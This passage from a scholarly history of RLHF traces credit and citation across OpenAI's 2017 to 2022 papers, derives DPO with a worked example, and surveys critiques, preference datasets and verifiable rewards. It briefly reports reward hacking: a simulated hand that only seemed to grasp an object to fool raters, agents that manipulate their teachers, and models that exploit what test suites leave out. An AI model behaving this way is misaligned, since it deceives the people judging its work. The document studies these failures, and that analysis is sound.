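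Christiano and colleagues' reference list has gaps. It includes the longer German paper of 2012 but not the 2011 paper by Cheng's group that it extends. It includes two language projects, the Japanese dialogue work of 2012 and the Stanford block game of 2016, but not the Cambridge dialogue system of 2016, which is a closer precedent than either. The Heidelberg translation work and Cornell's checkout robot are also missing. These gaps probably reflect where the team looked. They cite a 2013 workshop survey of preference-based RL by Wirth and Fürnkranz, which gave them a guide to the European work on control tasks but would have been little help in finding language research.

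Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues no longer cited the early work, mentioning only "a long history of work learning such models from humans through interaction." Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote both papers, so the 2019 team knew the literature. But they had moved to a new subject, and devoted the related-work discussion to language research instead. They also write that reward learning with deep networks had been confined to fairly simple simulated environments. That is not quite right, since they go on to cite the Heidelberg study that trained a neural reward estimator on students' judgments and used it to improve a translation network.

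Ouyang and colleagues cite about 90 works, the oldest from 2013, so their list leaves out the founding papers on preference-based RL, as well as Wilson's paper and the first TAMER papers. They write that RLHF was "originally developed" for simulated robots and Atari games, and cite the 2017 paper and its 2018 follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues. This is fair if RLHF means the version with deep networks, but if it means fitting a reward to people's comparisons and training an agent on it, the claim contradicts the 2017 paper, which credits Akrour's group.

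Lack of space probably doesn't explain the omission, because the list is twice as long as the 2017 one. Researchers normally cite the work closest to their own, and by 2022 that meant earlier papers on language, many of them from OpenAI. An origin story can get shorter this way without anyone intending to deny credit.

### What InstructGPT's authors said had influenced them

Ouyang and colleagues name influences from outside the company. They write that the work on summarising was "in turn influenced by similar work using human feedback as a reward" in dialogue, translation, semantic parsing (turning a question into a formal query), story generation, review generation and evidence extraction. They cite nine papers for these, several from universities.

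Stiennon and colleagues had listed the same nine papers two years earlier, under the same six headings and in the same order, but wrote only that human feedback had "also been used" as a reward in other domains. The two papers share four authors, so reusing the list was natural, but changing "also been used" to "influenced" added a claim that the earlier work had affected the later paper. Neither paper explains that influence, so the later sentence is weak evidence that any of the nine shaped the method.

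Two of the entries fit badly. One is a 2016 paper by Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues on training translation networks with RL. Stiennon and colleagues cite it twice in the same paragraph, once as an example of human feedback and once as an example of optimising an automatic score. Only the second description is correct, because the reward was BLEU, which a program calculates.

The other is the Heidelberg group's 2018 study with eBay customers, in which the reward model failed. Ziegler and colleagues cite the group's study with student raters from the same year, which is a much closer precedent, but the 2020 and 2022 papers do not cite it.

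The Heidelberg student study had also measured whether people judge text more reliably by rating it or by comparing it, a choice that Stiennon and colleagues had to make. They justify their use of comparisons by citing a different paper, about evaluating chatbots. Presumably they found the Heidelberg study useful as an example of RL with human feedback but did not use its results.

### Borrowing that the researchers describe

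A citation with a stated purpose is better evidence of influence than a mention in a list. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues identified which parts of their method resembled work by the groups of Akrour, Wilson and Daniel.

Even these statements establish only that Christiano and colleagues knew the earlier work by June 2017, not when they had read it. They write in one place that their way of collecting feedback "closely follows" Wilson's, and in another that their comparisons are "very similar" to his. The first wording suggests that they started from his paper, but the second would also fit if they had noticed the resemblance later. They also write that Akrour's group used hand-coded features, when that group had mostly derived them by clustering, which suggests that they had not worked closely with the group's algorithm.

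For language models, the clearest debt is the KL penalty, without which the model wrote nonsense. Ziegler and colleagues say they add it "following" the two papers by Jaques and colleagues, and Stiennon and colleagues credit the later of the two. Ouyang and colleagues still use the penalty but no longer cite the earlier paper, which had introduced it for music. They cite the later one among the influences from dialogue.

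Stiennon and colleagues also write that they "follow" both Ziegler's paper and the Darmstadt paper by Böhm and colleagues, a direct acknowledgement of university work on language. But the Darmstadt paper and Ziegler's appeared in the same month, and Stiennon's team was continuing OpenAI's own project, with most of the same people. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues mention the Darmstadt work as an application of RLHF to summaries, which makes a parallel invention look like a use of the labs' method.

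The reward model's credited origins also changed between 2017 and 2020, although its formula stayed the same. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues traced the formula to Bradley and Terry's statistics and to a choice rule from mathematical psychology, and compared it with chess ratings. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues, with Christiano as team leader, wrote that their approach to reward modelling was "developed in prior work on learning to rank", a field that trains systems to put search results in order. They cited Joachims's papers on clicks and other work going back to 1989.

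Both accounts reasonably describe where the mathematics had been used before, but they can't both describe how it reached OpenAI unless the team learned it twice. The earlier account is the better guide because it is closer to the time when the team first chose the formula. The later one still shows that the labs did notice some search research, though only after the method was working.

A work was used, and not merely cited, if the later paper would have been different without it. Without the eBay study, the 2020 paper would have had one fewer reference. Without Jaques's work, it would have lacked part of its training objective, at least until someone else thought of it. Without *TL;DR*, the collection of about three million Reddit posts with summaries that Völske and colleagues published in 2017, Stiennon's team would not have had the task on which they trained their models. They used a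 filtered version with 123,169 posts. Shahbaz Syed, who helped build the collection, also answered questions about it for Ziegler's team. Datasets rarely feature in arguments about who invented a method, but this one was more necessary to the 2020 results than most of the papers on learning from feedback.

### Readers, co-authors and colleagues

Acknowledgements show who was in contact with the labs. Christiano and colleagues (2017) thank nine people for reading drafts, and the first two named are Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot. Both had co-written a 2016 paper on inferring a reward from scores (El Asri and colleagues), which the 2017 paper cites. By April 2017 they had also co-written a paper on learning from demonstrations with a team largely from DeepMind, so they were probably already colleagues of Leike and Christiano's other DeepMind co-authors.

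Two people who had published on learning from human judgments therefore read the paper before it came out. They could have pointed the team to earlier work, but people usually ask for comments on a draft once the experiments are well advanced, so the names are better evidence of how the reference list became so thorough than of where the algorithm came from. None of the nine readers belonged to Akrour's group, Wirth's, Wilson's or the TAMER group.

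In 2016 Leike wrote a workshop paper with David Krueger, Owain Evans and John Salvatier about agents that incur a penalty whenever they observe their reward. Christiano and colleagues cite it next to Akrour's 2012 paper when they discuss the ideal way to choose questions. So Leike had approached the scarcity of feedback from another direction, as Christiano had with his writing on agents that see only part of their reward. This makes it more plausible that the 2017 team reached the loop partly by itself and then recognised it in the French work.

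The career links that are easiest to document concern RL and not preferences:

- John Schulman was the first author of the TRPO paper, written at Berkeley, and of the PPO paper, written at OpenAI. The 2017 robots learned with TRPO and the language models with PPO. He also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.
- Ryan Lowe worked full-time on the 2020 summarisation project for most of its duration and led the InstructGPT team with Leike. He is almost certainly the "R. Lowe" who co-wrote Bahdanau's 2016 paper on RL for translation, along with Joelle Pineau, Aaron Courville and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal's universities.
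- Bahdanau did not join these projects, but he co-wrote Jaques's paper on the KL penalty and, in 2018, a paper with Leike on learning a reward model from examples of completed instructions. Ziegler and colleagues cite both.

Researchers trained at universities thus brought the optimisation algorithms and experience of using RL on text, but there is no comparable person for preference-based RL. Akrour and colleagues worked in Orsay in 2012, and Akrour's next known move was to Darmstadt, the other centre of the field. Kreutzer went from Heidelberg to Google, too late to have affected OpenAI's first experiments on language. None of the four lab papers was written by, or thanks, Akrour, Kreutzer, Wirth, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier, Wilson or Knox. If the labs' ideas about preferences came from outside at all, they seem to have come through papers.

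Inside OpenAI, people did carry the method from one project to the next. Christiano co-wrote all four papers, and Jeff Wu co-wrote all three on language. At least six of the contractors whom Stiennon and colleagues thank for their judgments also appear in the InstructGPT acknowledgements. These labellers had already learned to judge text the way the researchers wanted. Published papers can describe such training, but readers would still need to find or train labellers themselves. This continuity helps explain why OpenAI could move from summaries to general instructions within two years.

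By 2022 outside researchers were influencing the evaluation more than the algorithm. Ouyang and colleagues thank Evans and Stephanie Lin for pointing out that an automatic measure on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test the two had helped create, overstated the gains of the models trained with RL. Their correction affected what the company could claim about its models, and most of the papers in the list of nine influences cannot be shown to have had as much effect. Evans had read the draft of the 2017 paper too. Ouyang and colleagues also thank several researchers for discussions, including Su Lin Blodgett, whose critical review of research on bias in language technology they cite.

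### Reading citation counts

Comparing total citations of Akrour's papers and the 2017 paper can mislead, because RLHF became a much larger subject after ChatGPT, and a growing field raises the totals for old and new papers alike. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 200 papers on the subject cite an early work in one year, and 60 of 2,000 do so a few years later. Its citations have tripled, but its share has fallen from 10 percent to 3. The higher total could be mistaken for a rediscovery of the early work, although a typical new paper is less likely to cite it. A fair comparison needs the number of papers on the subject in each year, and has to count papers on language models separately from papers on robots, because researchers in the two areas cite differently.

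Citation counts also miss credit that passes through an intermediate paper. Akrour gains no citation from the InstructGPT paper, although Ouyang and colleagues cite the 2017 paper, in which Akrour's work is acknowledged as the closest precedent. Readers have to open the 2017 paper to learn this, and fewer have a reason to do so as more people cite InstructGPT for the method.

Surveys have a similar effect. The survey of preference-based RL that Wirth and colleagues published in December 2017 gave later researchers one convenient reference for many separate algorithms. Citing it acknowledges the field, but a database credits Wirth and colleagues and not the teams that designed the algorithms. Surveys themselves can cite even rarely used papers for the sake of completeness. Kaufmann and colleagues list several of Wirth's papers, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement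 Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the original TAMER paper of 2008. These citations show that researchers writing about the whole subject knew the older work, but they give little indication of whether someone training a language model had read it.

The 2017 paper, by contrast, gains citations because researchers who mention RLHF in passing need something to cite for the term, and InstructGPT's phrase "originally developed" points them to it. Many of those citations are probably no better as evidence of how closely people read the 2017 experiments than the eBay citation is as evidence of what Stiennon's team took from Heidelberg. A large gap between the 2017 paper's citation count and Akrour's would show which paper researchers treat as the starting point, but not how much of the 2017 method was new.

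## How universities took up RLHF after InstructGPT

### The field takes the companies' name

After 2022, university researchers who had studied preferences for years had to decide what to call their subject. Kaufmann and colleagues adopted the name RLHF, which they date to company papers of 2021 and 2022, and widened it to cover all ten kinds of feedback they list that a person can give an agent. Preference-based RL covers four of these, all comparisons or rankings. Scores and good-or-bad verdicts belong to semi-supervised RL, the setting Christiano had written about in 2016.

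The wider meaning of RLHF gives credit to work that nobody called RLHF at the time, such as TAMER, which learned to play Tetris from button presses. But it makes PbRL, the older field, a special case of the younger one. A search for "RLHF" also misses older papers, since most work from before 2021 used other terms. Lambert's textbook mentions one, "reinforcement learning from human preferences".

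The survey by Hüllermeier, who helped found PbRL, and his co-authors traces modern RLHF to the 2011 papers in its introduction, but its abstract calls PbRL a "related setting" on which RLHF builds. Its criteria for including papers favour the labs' work. It mainly looks for methods in which a learned reward model is the only source of information about the goal, people give feedback during training, and the agent never has to wait for that feedback. The method Christiano's team published in 2017 met all these conditions. Akrour's 2011 robot did not, because it had to wait for the expert to rank each demonstration before continuing.

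Some researchers kept the old name, preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL). *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024), a review from the University of Waterloo in Canada, uses it for a framework that includes the newer, more scalable approaches.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

The largest change a university made to the method itself came from Stanford. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) objected that RLHF for language models is complicated and often unstable. RLHF needs several models, and the policy has to keep writing answers during training for the reward model to score. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), maximises the same objective as OpenAI's, reward minus a KL penalty, but needs no separate reward model and no RL.

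The derivation starts by supposing that someone knew the true reward r(x, y) for every answer y to a prompt x. The policy that earns the most reward after the penalty would then be

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π0 is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is the sum of π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that no policy can do better, rewrite the objective in terms of π*. For any policy π, the average reward minus the penalty equals

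β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence between π and π* is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

This formula is of little use by itself, because nobody can add up all possible answers. Even the 24-token continuations in OpenAI's 2019 experiment had about 10¹¹³ possibilities. The Stanford group therefore turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

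r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π0(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Anyone who had the best policy could read the rewards off it, apart from the unknown Z(x). But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so β ln Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β ln(π*(A|x) / π0(A|x)) − β ln(π*(B|x) / π0(B|x))

The chance that a person prefers A to B now depends only on how far the policy has raised or lowered each answer's probability. Let a be the ratio of A's probability to its starting probability, and b the same ratio for B. Then

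P(A preferred to B) = a^β / (a^β + b^β)

DPO replaces π* with the model being trained and adjusts that model to maximize the probability of people's recorded choices, using the same log loss that RLHF uses to train a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this loses no generality, because any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent that a policy can express in this way.

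### One pair in numbers

In this example, a prompt has only three possible answers, and β is 1. Answers A and B have the scores from the Bradley–Terry example, 1.5 and 0.5, so the predicted probability that a person will prefer A over B is 0.73.

| Answer | Starting probability | Score | Starting probability × exp(score) | Best policy | Ratio to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.896 | 0.444 | 2.22 |
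| B | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.824 | 0.408 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.148 | 0.49 |

The products add up to Z = 2.02, and dividing each by Z gives the best policy. The ratios for A and B are enough to recover the prediction, because 2.22 / (2.22 + 0.82) is 0.73.

In training nobody knows the scores, only that a person preferred A. The model begins as a copy of the starting model, so both ratios are 1, the prediction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If a few updates raise A from 0.20 to 0.30 and lower B from 0.50 to 0.40, the ratios become 1.5 and 0.8, the prediction rises to 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.43. The size of each update is proportional to the predicted probability that the person preferred B, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.35. The Stanford group think this weighting matters because a model can degenerate if training only raises the preferred answers and lowers the rejected ones.

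The KL penalty now enters through β. With β at 0.1, the model can predict a probability of 0.73 only if A's ratio is about 22,000 times B's. A weak penalty therefore lets a single preference change the model a lot, as it does in RLHF.

Another weakness of the loss is that it doesn't change when the probabilities of A and B fall by the same factor. If both halve, to 0.15 and 0.20, the ratios halve too and the prediction stays at 0.65. The lost probability goes to C, which nobody has judged, and A becomes less likely than it was at the start even though a person chose it.

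### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters:

- **Film reviews.** The model had to continue a review in a positive tone. A program that rates sentiment made the comparisons and also supplied the true reward. At every distance from the starting model, DPO earned more reward than PPO did, even when PPO trained on the true reward itself.
- **Reddit summaries.** The group used the human comparisons that OpenAI had collected for its 2020 paper. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat those of Reddit users about 61 percent of the time, and PPO's beat them 57 percent of the time. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58 percent of the time.
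- **News articles.** The same two summarisers worked on articles unlike their training data. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36 percent of the time, against 26 percent for PPO's.
- **Dialogue.** Here the data were 170,000 dialogues that Anthropic had released. DPO improved on the answers that people had preferred in the data. Only a far more expensive approach did about as well, which was to generate 128 answers to each question and keep the one that a reward model scored highest.

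The human comparison is the most direct evidence, but with 272 responses, chance could shift the 58 percent by about six points either way. People agreed with one another on only 65 percent of these pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often, but with a simple prompt it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the group added conciseness to the prompt.

The case against PPO is weaker for dialogue. The researchers tried a publicly available model trained with PPO, but no prompt they tried made it better than a pretrained model without fine-tuning, so they used the best of 128 answers as a stand-in for PPO. The results show that DPO beat the PPO that a university could readily obtain in 2023, but not how DPO would have compared with PPO run by OpenAI's engineers on much larger models.

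DPO can still over-optimise its reward, which is now implicit in the policy but still estimated from limited comparisons. The group noticed a slight decline in performance late in training on dialogue and asked whether over-optimisation was the cause. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, mentions a later variant that replaces the KL divergence with a different measure of distance and, unlike standard DPO, is provably robust to over-optimisation.

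### What PbRL had already described

Six years earlier, Wirth and colleagues had described learning a policy directly as one of three ways to learn behaviour from preferences. In their formulation, a policy satisfies a preference if it is more likely to produce the better trajectory than the worse one. The simplest loss is the worse trajectory's probability minus the better one's. They saw that this was not enough, since the difference could be tiny and satisfying one preference could mean violating another.

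In the three-answer example, A has a probability of 0.30 and B has 0.40 after a few updates, so the policy still violates the preference by the survey's standard. Under DPO, the same policy already predicts with 65 percent probability that A is preferred, because DPO compares each answer's probability with that answer's starting probability. This standard is better for text. Almost any language model gives a long answer a lower probability than a short one, so a rule that compared raw probabilities would penalize length regardless of quality.

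DPO also avoids the practical limits of earlier algorithms for direct learning. Wilson's needed a distance measure, and Busa-Fekete's needed new judgments on every pair of policies. The most similar earlier algorithm for language, the Heidelberg group's pairwise algorithm of 2016, used each judgment once and needed two new translations from the current system for every comparison. DPO can train many times on the same fixed set of comparisons, including comparisons that someone else paid for.

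Rafailov and colleagues misdescribe this background. They write that PbRL algorithms "generally" estimate a scoring function first and then optimise it, but one of their examples is the 2014 paper by Busa-Fekete's group, whose algorithm ranks whole policies by their wins and never estimates a score. They cite neither Wilson's paper nor the PbRL survey, so DPO looks like a sharper break with the older field than it was. But they do cite Cornell's checkout robot, the dueling bandit, Heidelberg's study with student raters and the 2016 paper by Jaques's group that brought in the KL penalty, none of which the InstructGPT paper cites.

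The mathematics of DPO reached Stanford by another route. For its formula for the best policy, *Direct Preference Optimization* cites several earlier works, the oldest a 2007 paper on robot control by Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal. Peters later worked at Darmstadt and co-wrote *Active Reward Learning* there. According to the DPO paper's statement of contributions, the project grew partly out of Sharma's suggestion to replace PPO with weighted regression, the kind of method Peters and Schaal had used. DPO thus owes a good deal to university robotics, but more to its research on RL than to its research on preferences.

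Wirth and colleagues left open the problem of comparing trajectories with different starting states. DPO can't handle the similar problem of comparing answers to different prompts, because Z(x) cancels only when both answers belong to the same prompt. Chatbot data satisfy this condition by design, but the video clips that Christiano's contractors compared did not.

### Theory and criticism

Statisticians and theorists also took up RLHF. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) treated it as a problem in statistical estimation, with support from the US National Science Foundation. "K-wise" means that a labeller judges several answers at once, as InstructGPT's labellers did. The paper cites Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper and the 2014 algorithm of Busa-Fekete's group, along with Anthropic's 2022 papers.

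Comparisons between answers only partly determine a reward model's scores. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the scores of all the answers to one prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. This does not harm training, but it limits what anyone can infer from the scores. If labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, a score of 3 for an answer to one question and 1 for an answer to another is no evidence that the first answer is better.

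*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a long critical survey from 2023, lists 32 authors, of whom 29 name a university and none names a company that trains large language models. Several had worked on machines that learn from people before ChatGPT. Bıyık, Sadigh and Dragan had designed questions for robots and cars to ask, and Hadfield-Menell had written *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with Dragan. Kaufmann and colleagues refer readers to the survey for the pitfalls of RLHF and give two examples: an agent that manipulates its teacher into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy, and an agent that exploits errors in human judgment. OpenAI's simulated hand had already exploited such errors in 2017, when it only seemed to grasp an object.

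Other critics questioned how human feedback was collected and how little companies disclosed. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and concluded that it was still unclear how to collect feedback efficiently, effectively and without bias, especially on questions of personal values. Lambert and colleagues pointed out that outsiders test finished chatbots heavily but that companies had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously. The public could therefore not inspect the component that encodes the labellers' values.

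### Preference data from outside the labs

To study whose preferences a model learns, researchers need to know who gave each judgment, and InstructGPT's labellers were not a sample of any public. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), from another team led by Kirk, records the judgments of 1,500 people with a profile of each. According to the later *PRISM-X* (2026), participants from 75 countries first filled in a survey and wrote a few sentences on how an AI system should behave. They then asked a question of their own and rated the answers of up to four language models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest, rating two more of its answers at every turn.

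Samples of 300 people in Britain and the United States matched each country's census by age, gender and ethnicity. The project also encouraged conversations about values and about subjects on which cultures disagree, where averaging over labellers hides the most disagreement. Its main limits are that the participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers. The team asked for ratings rather than comparisons, but two different ratings from the same person in the same turn also give a comparison.

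Chatbot Arena gathered far more judgments but little information about the people making them. LMSYS, a collaboration between Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, opened it to the public in May 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a ranking. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported more than 240,000 votes in *Chatbot Arena* and found that they agreed well with the judgments of expert raters. A year later the total had passed three million, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

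These votes rank finished models and need not be used for training. In this respect Arena continues Joachims's work on search engines more than Akrour's on robots, since it uses blind comparisons by ordinary users to find out which system is better. Zhu and Jordan, who wrote the theoretical paper with Jiao, also co-wrote the Arena paper.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena's votes to argue that people's standards for language models are rising. Many of the models on the site are fixed versions, so if the public judges one of them more harshly over time, the public has changed. A vote between two answers can hide rising standards, because the voter may think less of both answers, but the "both are bad" button can reveal them. People's judgments had also shifted in MacGlashan's experiment, where they rated the same step by a virtual dog differently depending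 on what the dog had done before.

### In textbooks and courses

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces DPO as a way to avoid the difficulty of training a reliable reward model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) calls it a popular method for tuning models on preferences. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) appeared only two years after the algorithm, which came from a university group, whereas the PbRL survey of 2017 appeared six years after that field's founding papers.

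Lambert, who worked at the Allen Institute for AI in 2023, teaches the broadest course on RLHF online, outside any university department, alongside his textbook. It covers reward models, RL, reasoning models, DPO and synthetic data, and then the nature of preferences. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert tells students that RLHF was meant to align models with human preferences but is now used in practice to make them effective. Because the companies don't publish their data, nobody outside can check whether a trained model reflects the instructions its labellers received. He calls the nature of preferences "a great academic problem".

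### Whose problem did universities adopt?

Universities after 2022 arguably worked mostly on the labs' problem. The Stanford group took their objective from the labs' work, described the pipeline as OpenAI's papers had, and trained on comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected. They then used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to judge the results. Without the companies' data, they could have tested DPO only on preferences generated by a program, as most of the European researchers had done before 2017. Arena's visitors likewise judge language models that others have built, and its fame depends partly on the companies that cite its rankings.

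Good preference data also remain hard to get. Lambert writes that very few open models come with their human preference data and a description of how they were collected, and that the best examples are from the chip company NVIDIA. The firms that supply labellers prefer well-known customers with large budgets, and their contracts often forbid publication. University researchers who design a better algorithm for learning from comparisons may still have to wait for a company to release the data.

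Yet universities had supplied parts of the problem the labs worked on. The KL penalty that DPO is built around goes back to Jaques's group, and the Reddit posts to Völske's. Universities also went beyond the labs' programme. InstructGPT's researchers had said openly that they aligned the model with a small group of people, but they had a product to improve. Kirk's team built a dataset around the question of which people to align models with, and the critics of 2023 examined failures that the companies had good reason to mention only briefly.

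The claim that universities made RLHF their own is strongest for the algorithm and for the question of whose preferences count, and weak for the vocabulary, the tasks and the data. Preference-based reinforcement learning contributed less to this new work than one might expect, given that it came first. Even the Stanford group, who knew some of the older papers, built their method from an RL formula and the labs' objective.

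Work has also begun to move from universities into business. Arena, which began as a research project, now sells companies tests of their models based on public votes. Lambert reports that its revenue reached an annual rate of about $100 million in 2026, about eight months after it began selling these tests.

### When a program can check the answer

Since about 2025, RL on answers that a program can check has taken over some of the training that RLHF used to do. A model solves a maths problem or writes code, and the reward depends on whether the solution is correct or the code passes its tests, so no labeller has to compare answers. Preferences are still used for questions with no right answer, such as which of Lambert's two goldfish poems is better.

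The scale of the change is hard to measure. In February, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) cited Chetan Rane, who runs Scale AI's RL products, as the source for a figure that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. Scale AI had recruited labellers for OpenAI's experiments of 2019 and 2022, so the shift in its business is useful evidence. But Rane was describing practice environments, such as imitation banking websites where models learn to complete tasks. His figure does not separate training on checkable rewards from training on human judgments, and it comes from a firm that sells practice environments.

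This change makes DPO, the best-known university contribution, less widely useful. DPO can learn only from preferences, which *Reinforcement Learning* lists as its main drawback, while PPO and its relatives can use any reward, including the result of a program's check. Turning such checks into preference pairs can close part of the gap. For example, a correct solution is preferred to an incorrect one, and when the prompt asks for lower case, an answer entirely in lower case is preferred to one with capitals. Lambert writes that in such narrow areas these automatic pairs can work better than pairs that someone judged for quality. Rane also said that RL needs much more computing than earlier kinds of training, which is a disadvantage for universities.

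Checkable rewards bring back the old problem with hand-written ones. A test suite only approximates good code, just as the CoastRunners score only approximated good racing, and a strong enough model will exploit what the tests leave out.

Research on preferences has meanwhile moved towards the differences between people. *PRISM-X*, published in May 2026, reports experiments in fine-tuning models for individual users, both real and simulated. It uses the PRISM data because few other datasets record both who gave each judgment and what that person said they wanted. Robotics researchers at Cornell and Stanford had earlier worked on the same task with a single user and a handful of hand-made features. A language model has no such list of features to start from, and the person it adapts to will rarely answer more than a few questions.

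In October 2026, Christiano told journalists that RLHF was "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point", BetaKit reported. The article gives no detailed reason. In the same session, he predicted that people would soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and would have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems. RLHF would run into the same difficulty, because it depends on people who can tell which of two results is better. Leike's team foresaw this in 2018, when they proposed helper agents for judging a novel that was too long to check by hand.

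Christiano's prediction is worth taking seriously because he helped introduce the method and has little reason to belittle it. He also leads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit looking for an alternative, but he put its chance of success closer to 10 percent than to 50. He said it was unclear which of the other alternatives would work, or when.
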